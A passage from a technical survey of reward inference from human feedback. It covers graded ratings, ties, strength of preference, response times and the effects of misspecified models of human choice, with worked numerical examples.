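Allowing for random answers doesn't solve the problem of infinite gaps, and it extends the problem to cases where people disagree a little. The formula can't predict that more than 95% of raters will choose A. When 99% do, the closest possible prediction is 95%, which requires an infinite gap. The contrary 1% of labels then count as random answers.

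Unlike smoothing and priors, the random-answer term describes slips, and it limits the damage they do. Suppose the other evidence suggests that A is better by 10 units and a rater then picks B. Under plain softmax, this label lowers the log-likelihood by 10, enough to move the estimate far towards B. With the random-answer term, the drop is only 3, however large the gap is.

Smoothing is easy to apply, but it treats one label and a hundred unanimous labels alike. It also shrinks gaps that were already finite, as the third row shows. The estimated gap should start small and grow as more labels agree, and the prior is the only one of these additions that makes it do so. But someone has to choose the prior's width, and with one label per pair that choice largely determines the answer. Combining a prior with a random-answer term keeps the gap finite and prevents one careless click from outweighing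 everything else.

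## Graded feedback: ratings, ties and strength of preference

The softmax rule does not extend directly to ratings from 1 to 5, because it needs a value for every option and the options here are the ratings themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the rule to labels of any kind, but the modeller still has to choose each label's value. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) follows Jeon and colleagues in mapping every rating of a clip to the clip itself. If we use that mapping directly in the softmax rule, all five ratings have the same value, so each has a probability of one fifth however good the clip is, and the rating carries no information.

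Suppose we instead let higher ratings count for more, and treat a rating of k as an option worth k × r, where r is the item's reward. Then

P(k) = exp(β × k × r) / Σ exp(β × j × r), with the sum over j = 1 to 5.

Each rating is exp(β × r) times as probable as the one below it, so the most likely rating is always 5 if r is positive and 1 if r is negative. With β = 1 and r = 1, the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.64. Reducing r to 0.1 makes them more even, but 5 is still the most likely, at 0.24. The probability of a 3 is never above 0.2, which it reaches only when r is 0 and all five ratings are equally likely. No reward function in this model can therefore predict that raters will consistently give an item 3 out of 5.

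The problem is the values we gave the ratings. If a rating's value is instead −½ × (k − r)², so that it falls as the rating moves away from the item's quality, an item of quality 3 gets a 3 with probability 0.40 at β = 1. But this assumes that raters treat the steps between ratings as equal, and a standard model works without that assumption.

### Cutting a noisy value into levels

In the ordered logit model, which Baur and colleagues use for ratings, the rater forms a noisy impression of the item's value V, and a set of thresholds cuts the range of impressions into levels. With logistic noise,

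P(level k or lower) = F(β × (t_k − V)), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and t_k is the threshold between level k and the next. The probability of a single level is the difference between two of these numbers. Suppose there are three levels with thresholds at −1 and 1, the item is worth 0.5 and β = 1. The lowest level has probability F(−1.5) = 0.18. The lowest two together have F(0.5) = 0.62, which leaves 0.44 for the middle level and 0.38 for the top. The middle level is the likeliest whenever the item's value is between −0.68 and 0.68. With only one threshold, the model is the previous section's approval formula, and the threshold is the reference point.

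An observer who saw only those three frequencies could work out where the thresholds lie relative to the item, but not their absolute positions. The log-odds of 0.18 and 0.62 are −1.5 and 0.5, so one threshold is 1.5 below the item and the other is 0.5 above it, which puts them 2 apart. Adding 10 to every threshold and every value changes no probability, and neither does doubling them all and halving β. Researchers therefore fix the location by convention, for instance by setting one threshold to zero, and the scale by setting β to 1, which measures everything in units of the rater's noise.

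Raters who use the scale differently have different thresholds. A lenient rater with thresholds at −2 and 0 gives the same item the top rating 62% of the time. An observer who assumes thresholds of −1 and 1 would conclude that the item is worth 1.5 instead of 0.5. This mistake would do little harm if the same rater judged every item, because it would raise all the values equally, but it would distort the ranking if different raters judged different items. Fitting separate thresholds for each rater solves this only when raters have some items in common, since otherwise a lenient rater looks the same as one who happened to get good items.

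*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles the scale more crudely, by rescaling the predicted returns of the rated clips so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method then sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the raters put in it. This adapts automatically to how lenient the raters are, but the rescaling lets one exceptional clip squeeze the others together. For example, returns of 0, 1, 2 and 20 become 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.

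### Ties

We can apply the same thresholds to the difference between two items. Let d be the value of A minus the value of B, with β = 1. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold α. A then wins with probability F(d − α), B wins with probability F(−d − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie.

Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom. It keeps the odds of A winning against B winning at e^d, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models so that equally good items tie half the time. At d = 1, the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are then 0.48,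 0.42 and 0.11 under Rao–Kupper, and 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14 under Davidson.

The choice between them matters when a researcher wants to keep using a plain Bradley–Terry model, which does not allow ties. The table shows the gap that this model would fit with unlimited data when the true gap is 1.

| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper raters | Davidson raters |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
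| Count each as half a win for both items | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Chatbot rankings have commonly counted a tie as half a win, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If raters follow the Davidson model at this setting, this method halves every inferred reward gap, which is equivalent to lowering β and does not change the gaps' relative sizes. If raters follow the Rao–Kupper model, it distorts the gaps unevenly.

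Most preference datasets were collected without a tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters who see no difference pick at random, which on average has the same effect as splitting the tie. They prove that under Rao–Kupper the fitted gap is always too small, by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), where θ = e^α. With the setting above, θ is 3 and the limit is 0.51. That is a sizeable error, because in one widely used dataset of human comparisons 84% of the estimated gaps lie between −0.6 and 2.94. Liu, Ge and Zhu correct for it during training, but the correction requires a value of θ, which can't be estimated from forced choices. They used language models to label the ties in their experiments because human data with ties are scarce.

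Developers often discard near-ties, and Chen and colleagues found some justification for this. They built tied pairs by taking, from 32 translations of each sentence, the two with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure. Adding these pairs to direct preference optimisation, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made the trained model worse. Adding them as ties, under either tie model, did not make it worse and kept it closer to the reference model. A tie implies equal rewards, so training on it favours keeping the ratio of the two answers' probabilities the same as in the reference model.

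Leaving a feature unmentioned can also work like a tie. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a language model how two items differ. If the model doesn't mention a feature, they treat this as evidence that the items are similar in that respect.

### Degrees of preference

Many datasets also record how much better the preferred answer is. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for example, use seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to 3 for "significantly better". Developers have mostly used these levels by modifying the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. In the table, d is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's.

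| Method | Loss for one comparison | Settings, from weak to strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log F(d − m) | m = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Weight | −w × log F(d) | w = 1, 2, 3 |
| Soft label | −p × log F(d) − (1 − p) × log F(−d) | p = 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that none of these losses comes from a model of how people assign degrees, and that someone has to pick the numbers. In the ordered logit, F(d − m) is the probability that a noisy impression of the difference exceeds m, so the margin loss in effect treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". It therefore doesn't stop the program from fitting a gap of 20 to such a pair.

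Weights affect the best-fitting gap only when raters disagree. If three raters find A slightly better and one finds B significantly better, each side has a total weight of 3 and the best-fitting gap is zero. When all raters agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite whether their preferences are weak or strong, as it is for unanimous binary labels. Soft labels give each degree of preference its own finite gap (0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94 for the settings in the table), but the developer chooses those gaps in advance.

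Afsharrad and colleagues use the ordered logit instead and learn the thresholds along with the rewards. If "slightly better" covers impressions between 0.5 and 1.5, the loss for that label is −log[F(1.5 − d) − F(0.5 − d)], which is lowest at d = 1 and rises on both sides.

Comparisons also fix the location of the thresholds, which ratings leave open. Swapping the two answers should turn "better" into "worse", and Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this symmetry forces the thresholds to mirror each other around zero. The scale can still be undetermined. The researchers prove that if every training pair's reward difference already lies between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so training never converges. They therefore penalise large thresholds. The size of the fitted rewards then depends partly on that penalty, so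 it is a less direct measure of how noisy the raters were.

Fang and colleagues place the tie and ordinal models in the same family as Bradley–Terry, so using finer labels doesn't remove the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences are transitive.

### Do learned thresholds work better?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on each of the two HelpSteer datasets, starting from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. The table shows their scores averaged over the six combinations of language model and dataset.

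| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordered logit, unrestricted thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Separate penalty at each threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Weight | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |

The symmetric version came first in 7 of the 12 tests, and a hand-set method came first in 4. On average, the symmetric version beat the best hand-set method by only one or two points, and the ordered logit without the symmetry restriction did worse than both margins and weights. Learned thresholds therefore helped modestly, and much of the gain seems to come from the symmetry.

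The gain is clearer in predicting the degree of preference. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The hand-set methods, with thresholds fitted to their rewards afterwards, predicted the exact level 11% to 16% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the seven levels would.

One model made 282 errors on RewardBench when trained with degrees of preference, compared with 433 under plain Bradley–Terry training, which ignores them. The average gap by which it favoured the wrong answer also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. The fall in errors is good evidence for using degrees. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because the penalty on thresholds shrinks the rewards, and dividing every reward by ten would shrink the gaps without correcting any errors.

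Moving every label by one level barely changed the scores, presumably because the thresholds moved with the labels. But all raters share one set of thresholds, so this test doesn't cover a team in which some raters are lenient and others strict.

### Ratings with a spread

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single reward. These are the probabilities a language model assigns to the digits when asked to rate the answer. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. An answer that divides opinion can have half its probability on 3 and half on 9, which a single number cannot express. Equal ratings count for neither answer, so the model implicitly allows ties. Two answers whose ratings are both spread evenly from 1 to 9 would each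 win 44% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

Comparisons alone don't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. The method can therefore also train on a quality label for each answer, which steers "bad" answers towards ratings of 1 to 3, "normal" ones towards 4 to 6 and "good" ones towards 7 to 9. On role-play data, where people had labelled quality carefully, the labels raised overall accuracy from 68.1% to 70.2%. With cruder labels, mostly from AI, average accuracy over four general benchmarks changed by less than a point in either direction. The labels improved calibration more, roughly halving the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Replacing the rating model with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter language model lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

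### Strength without asking

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so response times may show how strong a preference is without extra effort from the rater. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference d, with random jitter, until it reaches a boundary at a or −a. The choice probabilities are exactly Bradley–Terry with β = 2a, and the average decision time is a × tanh(a × d) / d.

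With a = 1, a person chooses the better option 99.8% of the time when d = 3 and 99.995% when d = 5. Distinguishing these two cases using only choices would take thousands of observations, but the average decision time drops from 0.33 to 0.20. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, and much more slowly when decision times are included. By their formulas, estimating a single gap of 3 to the same accuracy takes about 34 times as many observations without decision times as with them, compared with 1.8 times as many for a gap of 1.

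Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 3. At β = 1, A wins 53% of comparisons, although the average preference is for B by 0.2. B's supporters decide in about two thirds of the time that A's supporters take. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that adding response times makes it possible to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Their proof requires all raters to share the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious, because a hasty rater would otherwise look like one with a strong preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar result for adapting a reward model to new kinds of rater.

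*ResponseRank* assumes less about response times. It uses only their order, and only within one rater's work or another similar group, so that a slow reader doesn't seem indifferent to everything. It then fits the rewards so that faster comparisons tend to have larger reward gaps. To do this, it treats each comparison as an item in a Plackett–Luce ranking, with the reward gap as the item's value, and adds a dummy item with value 0 at the bottom. If the gaps from fastest to slowest are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the probability of that order, with the dummy last, is 0.50 × 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.16. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

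On simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% as much data. Results were less encouraging on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The researchers tested three signals of preference strength and measured accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Compared with Bradley–Terry, using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Using raters' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which was not significant. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because the workers also had to write justifications and fill in other labels, which could have obscured how long they spent deciding.

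Agreement among raters was the best signal, but it required four judgements per pair. A project with one rater per pair would have to collect four times as many labels to use it.

### Learning from ratings and everything else

Baur and colleagues combine ratings with comparisons, demonstrations and stops by multiplying their likelihoods, so they don't have to decide by hand how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. They tested the method on three small grids and three standard control tasks. In the table, a score of 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best behaviour found by training on the true reward.

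| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 41 | 80 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 59 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 60 | 47 | 46 | 95 |
| Swinging up a double pendulum | 74 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 57 | 116 | 69 | 94 |

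Each task had as many ratings as comparisons. Comparisons led to better behaviour on all three grids, but ratings led to better behaviour on all three control tasks, so neither format is better in general.

Combining feedback types helps partly because it provides more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, a single well-chosen type often beat a mixture on the grids, though mixtures still did well on the control tasks. Mixtures were also more robust to a wrong choice model. Extra noise in the ratings reduced performance on the first two grids by 28% and 49% when ratings were the only feedback, but not at all when the other three types were present. Wrong assumptions about the demonstrations still reduced the combined method's performance by at least half. Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback from the same family of choice models that the method assumes,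 so these results can't show how people's ratings and comparisons relate to each other.

### How much a finer label is worth

If the noise is the same, a graded label contains at least as much information as a binary one, because the observer can ignore the degree. How much more depends on the gap. The table uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely many labels would determine the gap. The table assumes β = 1 and, for seven levels, known thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

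| True gap | Binary labels worth one seven-level label | Limit with any number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 50 |

Strength of preference carries most of the information when one option is clearly better, because the binary labels are then nearly always the same. When the two options are close in value, it adds almost nothing, and a second rater's binary label is more informative than any refinement of the first rater's.

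Asking for strength of preference may also make people's answers noisier, because they have more to decide. The limit in the last column shrinks with the square of β. For a pair with no gap, even infinitely fine labels become worse than binary ones if the harder question lowers β by more than 13%. For a gap of 3, the threshold is 63%. None of these experiments measured how β changes when the same people answer both kinds of question, though that change would largely determine which kind is better.

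The MultiPref result suggests that stated strengths of preference can be too noisy to help much, but the drop from 433 to 282 errors suggests that they can help a good deal. Both tests scored reward models on picking the better answer, which depends only indirectly on strength of preference. Strength matters more directly when a system has to choose between gambles, as in the earlier choice between the main road and a coin toss.

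## What happens when people err systematically

Under the softmax rule, slips are independent and average out over many days, so an observer can still infer from the commuter's choices how the roads differ in value.

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose a commuter with β = 1 values the motorway at 2, the main road at 1 and the river road at 0, but consistently underrates the motorway by 1.5. They choose as though the motorway were worth 0.5, so they take it on 31% of days, the main road on 51% and the river road on 19%. An observer who assumes the softmax rule concludes that they prefer the main road to the motorway by 0.5. More data only make the observer surer of this. Each day's choice favours the wrong values over the true ones by a factor of about 1.3 on average, which comes to about 3,000 to 1 after thirty days. The observer can't detect the mistake from the choices alone, because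 the softmax rule with the wrong values fits their frequencies perfectly.

### A short-sighted chooser

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied such errors by simulation in *Human irrationality*, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inferred one against it. They altered the Bellman equation one part at a time. For example, changing the discount factor can make the simulated person short-sighted, and changing the transition probabilities can make them optimistic, pessimistic or wrong about how much control they have.

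In one of their examples, a grid contains one reward close to the person and another further away. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the close one because the other is beyond their horizon. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the observer knows it. The far reward is worth 4, but the observer thinks that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely. The person goes to the near reward every time. The table ignores discounting and shows what the observer believes if they assume the person is a softmax chooser with β = 1 who sees the whole grid.

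| Value of the far goal | Before any trips | After one trip | After three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 4 (the truth) | 20% | 3% | 0.02% |

The observer would have done better to ignore the trips. Chan and colleagues measure this kind of error by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. In this example, log-loss rises from 1.6 to 3.6 after one trip and to 8.5 after three. If the observer had known about the four-step horizon, log-loss would have stayed at 1.6, because the person would make the same trips whatever the far goal was worth.

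### How a known bias can help

Short-sightedness makes it harder to infer the value of distant goals from a person's choices, but it can make the value of near goals easier to infer. Suppose the observer knows that the far goal is worth 4 and wants to learn whether the near goal is worth 0 or 1. A perfect planner walks to the far goal in both cases. A short-sighted person stops at the near goal if it is worth 1 and has no reason to stop if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows the person is short-sighted can infer the near goal's value.

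Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions, using an observer who knew exactly how the simulated person erred. Given 30 recorded steps, the observer inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias they tried, except a distorted sense of gains and losses. Moderate optimism was the most informative.

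Another simulation had a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The four candidate reward functions differed only in how much the driver wanted to keep up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and this difference in behaviour raised the typical probability to 50%.

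An observer learns more from behaviour that changes when the reward changes, provided the observer knows how it changes. These results don't show that biased people are easier to learn from in general, because many settings made inference worse and the main comparison used the best setting of each bias. The benchmark was also weak, since perfect choosers reveal little about strength of preference. An ordinary softmax chooser with β = 10 came third in the random environments, so random noise supplied much of the same benefit.

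### The cost of assuming softmax anyway

When the observer instead assumed a softmax chooser with β = 10 throughout, inference became much worse, and the loss in accuracy was far greater than the differences between biases. In some cases the observer's estimate ended up further from the truth than its prior. The high β contributed to these errors. Fitting a lower β can limit the harm from some biases, as Ghosal and colleagues found for short-sighted people.

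In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still inferred the reward better than one who assumed softmax. This held even when the observer got the form of short-sightedness wrong. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply, and an observer who confused the two still did better than one who assumed no short-sightedness. This is encouraging, but the observer had to know which kind of error to look for.

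### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the choice model can harm reward inference. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

In the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that if actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any recorded data there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like, but whose reward the observer gets wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance. The proof builds this person around the data. If the data show a driver stopping at a certain distance from the kerb, for example, the person could be someone who,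 under one particular reward function, is a billion times likelier than the model predicts to stop within a trillionth of the available range around that spot. This spike contains only about 0.1% of the probability, so the person behaves almost as the model predicts. But the recorded stop lies on the spike, so it is overwhelming evidence for that reward function, which the observer misses because the model doesn't include the spike.

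Nobody errs like this. The proof places the spike after looking at the data, and a person with such a spike would stop there only about once in a thousand times. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition that rules such people out and prove that, on average over datasets,

squared distance between inferred and true reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the choice model.

The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward changes. For a softmax choice with β = 1 between two options whose values differ by at most 3, c is 0.045 and the multiplier 2/c is 44. The bound applies to the squared distance, so the choice model must be 100 times more accurate to make the limit on the distance ten times smaller.

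Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Most preferences seem to work this way, although Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the condition fails. They also assume that the data would identify the reward uniquely if the choice model were right.

The formulas for particular biases are too loose to use as estimates. Suppose a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.8 and the observer assumes 0.9, with four actions and rewards of at most 1. The formula then limits the error in the choice model to 40, but a model that gave all four actions equal probability would be wrong by at most 1.39. The formulas do show that the error shrinks in proportion to the bias.

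The experimental results agreed with the optimistic theorem. Small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in three grids where the unknown was the value of a goal and in a game where it was the position of a landing pad. This held for simulated players who misjudged the physics and for those who had not finished learning the game.

Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the observer's choice model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. The test was favourable because every step moved the choice model straight towards the correct one. A researcher improving a model of real people has no correct model to move towards, and might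 correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it.

### Mistakes that persist

People also tend to repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. If an observer already knows the reward, the usual softmax model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because in that model each choice is independent of earlier ones.

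Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to entire policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy).

The person draws one policy and keeps to it, so early choices help predict later ones. The model also needs a starting distribution over policies, which Laidlaw and Dragan set to favour people who usually do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose β = 1, a policy's value is measured per day, and a commuter with known values of (2, 1, 0) takes the main road for four days. With that starting distribution, the predicted probability that the commuter takes the main road on the fifth day rises from 29% before the first trip to 91%. Under the usual softmax rule, it stays at 24%.

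The difference also affects inferences about rewards. Suppose the observer is unsure whether the values are (2, 1, 0) or (1, 2, 0). Under the usual rule, four trips on the main road favour the second set of values by 55 to 1. If the commuter picks a road once and sticks to it, the four trips amount to a single choice, and the odds are only 2.7 to 1. Treating a repeated mistake as several independent choices can therefore make an observer confident in the wrong values.

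In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver soup together, the usual softmax model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy version predicted them nearly as well as a program trained to imitate a separate set of human players, although it learned only from the earlier part of the same game, less than three minutes of play. This is strong evidence that people's mistakes persist.

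The researchers knew the rewards throughout and did not try to infer them, so it is less clear what their results imply for inferring rewards. A model can predict individual actions badly and still let an observer identify the best action, as one of the theorems below shows. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they argue that if the softmax rule cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the reward when it is unknown.

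### People who are still learning

Other mistakes fade as people learn their own preferences. Someone new to a film service may watch a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and an observer who treats the early choices as settled tastes will be misled. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences when the person sees their own rewards but the observer sees only the person's choices.

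If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can recover only the best action. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers may never reveal whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The best action is easy to recover, though, because the observer can assume that whatever the person last did in a given situation is best there, and will lose hardly more than the person does while learning.

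The observer can learn more if the person chooses by softmax over estimates that improve with experience. Suppose the errors in those estimates add up to 10 over the first 100 choices and to 100 over the first 10,000. The average error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the early errors have less and less effect on how often the person chooses each option overall, and the observer can recover the rewards from those frequencies. This requires a known β, a convention that fixes the total of the rewards, and estimates that become accurate for every option. The last condition can fail if, for example, a commuter gives up on the motorway after one bad morning and so might never learn that they misjudged it.

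### What survives a wrong choice model

Skalse and Abate state exactly which of an observer's errors are harmless, given unlimited data. Their observer assumes the person follows a softmax rule over optimal action values, and picks a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour. The table shows what is guaranteed to be correct about that reward function.

| How the person really chooses | Best policies | Ranking of all policies |
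|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Any other rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest | Yes | No |
| Softmax, but planning with different transition probabilities | No | No |
| Softmax, but with a different discount factor | No | No |

The second row covers many kinds of strange behaviour. Suppose a commuter values the motorway, main road and river road at 2, 1 and 0, takes the motorway on 90% of days and picks a road at random on the rest. The commuter then chooses the three roads with probabilities 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, and an observer with β = 1 infers values of (3.3, 0, 0). The observer correctly ranks the motorway first but wrongly ranks the main road equal to the river road. To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs the person to really choose by softmax, although β may be wrong and may even vary with the reward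 function.

The commuter who underrates the motorway falls outside the table's first two rows, because their likeliest road is not the best one.

If the observer instead assumes the softmax model with soft action values, a wrong β still does not harm the ranking. But the guarantee in the second row no longer applies, because this model sometimes makes a worse action more likely than a better one, as with the short cut through the housing estate. An observer who assumes exact optimality has no protection against any error.

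The last two rows describe common human errors. Suppose the commuter remembers closures too vividly and plans as though the level crossing is open half the time, when it is open 80% of the time. If the rest of the trip is worth 3 when the crossing is open and −2 when it is closed, the commuter values the main road at −0.8 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2)) = −0.35, not 1. An observer who knows what the rest of the trip is worth, and assumes that the commuter knows the true odds, explains the commuter's avoidance of the main road by lowering the reward of the first leg from −0.8 to −2.15. The observer wrongly concludes that the commuter dislikes the first leg more than they do.

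Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest mismatch in transition probabilities or discounting removes any useful guarantee. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. With any mismatch, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between unrelated reward functions.

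Another of their theorems concerns small errors of any kind in the person's choice probabilities. Suppose someone prefers one road to another by 0.01. At β = 1 they take the preferred road 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit reduces this to 49.75%, the observer infers the opposite preference. The behaviour has changed by half a percentage point, but the distance between the true and inferred reward functions is 1.

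The proof of that theorem uses reward functions very close to zero, under which the person hardly cares what happens, so the reversed preference would lose them almost no reward. Skalse and Abate show that ruling out such small rewards is not enough. Potential shaping can add 9 to the first leg of every route and take 10 from the second, which makes the rewards large but leaves the difference between the routes at 0.01. An observer would need to know that the differences in value between the person's options are not tiny, and would also need an upper limit on those differences, because near-perfect choosers reveal so little.

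### Why the experiments look better than the theorems

Hong and colleagues found that small modelling errors did little harm, while Skalse and Abate prove that they can be disastrous. Both are right, because they allow for different reward functions. In the example of the level crossing, the error in the inferred reward is

0.9 × (error in the probability) × (difference between the two continuations).

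With an error of 0.01 in the probability, this is only 0.045 when the difference is 5, but 45 when the difference is 5,000. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards, and each of their experiments had a single unknown number, such as the value of one goal. The theorems also cover enormous rewards that cancel in ordinary behaviour, as do those about transfer to new environments.

This kind of structure protects the observer because the theorems about transitions and discounting rely on reward functions that differ only by redistribution or potential shaping. If a designer knows that only one kind of event carries a reward, no two candidate reward functions can differ in that way, so the proofs no longer apply. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this but point out that the designer must be right about the structure. Even then, the observer recovers the full ranking of policies only if the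 person's false beliefs change their behaviour in the same way that a different β would.

Structure isn't always enough. Chan and colleagues used only 64 candidate reward functions in their simulations and still found results worse than the prior. Their biases were often strong, whereas Hong and colleagues started with no bias and increased it gradually. The two studies also used different measures. In the table of near and far goals, the observer's best guess can never be wrong by more than 4, but the log-loss keeps growing with every trip. An observer who only needs a rough estimate of one quantity can probably tolerate a mild bias, but acting on the stated probabilities is riskier because they can be very wrong.

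### Can an observer learn the errors as well?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that it is impossible to separate a person's errors from their reward using behaviour alone. Researchers therefore cannot correct a wrong choice model by inferring both from behaviour alone.

The softmax rule gives the simplest example. Only the product of β and the reward affects the choice probabilities, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. A commuter with β = 1 and values of (2, 1, 0) behaves exactly like one with β = −1 and values of (−2, −1, 0), who dislikes the motorway most and yet takes it most often. The same is true of whole paths and of soft action values, where reversing both signs reverses every value. (With Q*, the reversed chooser must also plan for the worst continuation instead of the best.) These accounts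 and others all predict 67%, 24% and 9% for the three roads:

| How the commuter chooses | What the roads are worth to them |
|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Softmax with β = −1, so that worse roads are likelier | −2, −1, 0 |
| Softmax with β = 1, but overrating the motorway by 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0 |
| Fixed habit, whatever the roads are worth | Anything |

An observer can reduce the ambiguity left by potential shaping by watching the person in a second environment. Reversing both signs creates a worse ambiguity, because it leaves the chooser's behaviour unchanged in every environment.

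Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here because very different accounts of the same behaviour can be almost equally simple. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that contains both the person's way of choosing and their reward function. Whatever account the shortest fitting program contains, running it produces the behaviour, and a few fixed lines of code can then turn that behaviour into a different account. One addition makes the person a perfect chooser whose only wish is to do exactly what they do. Another makes them act purely from habit and want nothing. It also takes hardly any code to negate the reward function and have the person pursue its opposite, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

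These degenerate accounts are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest account that fits. The true account could easily be much longer, because a realistic description of a person has to specify all their biases and wants, which is more information than the behaviour contains. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour the true account only slightly, and may well favour a degenerate one.

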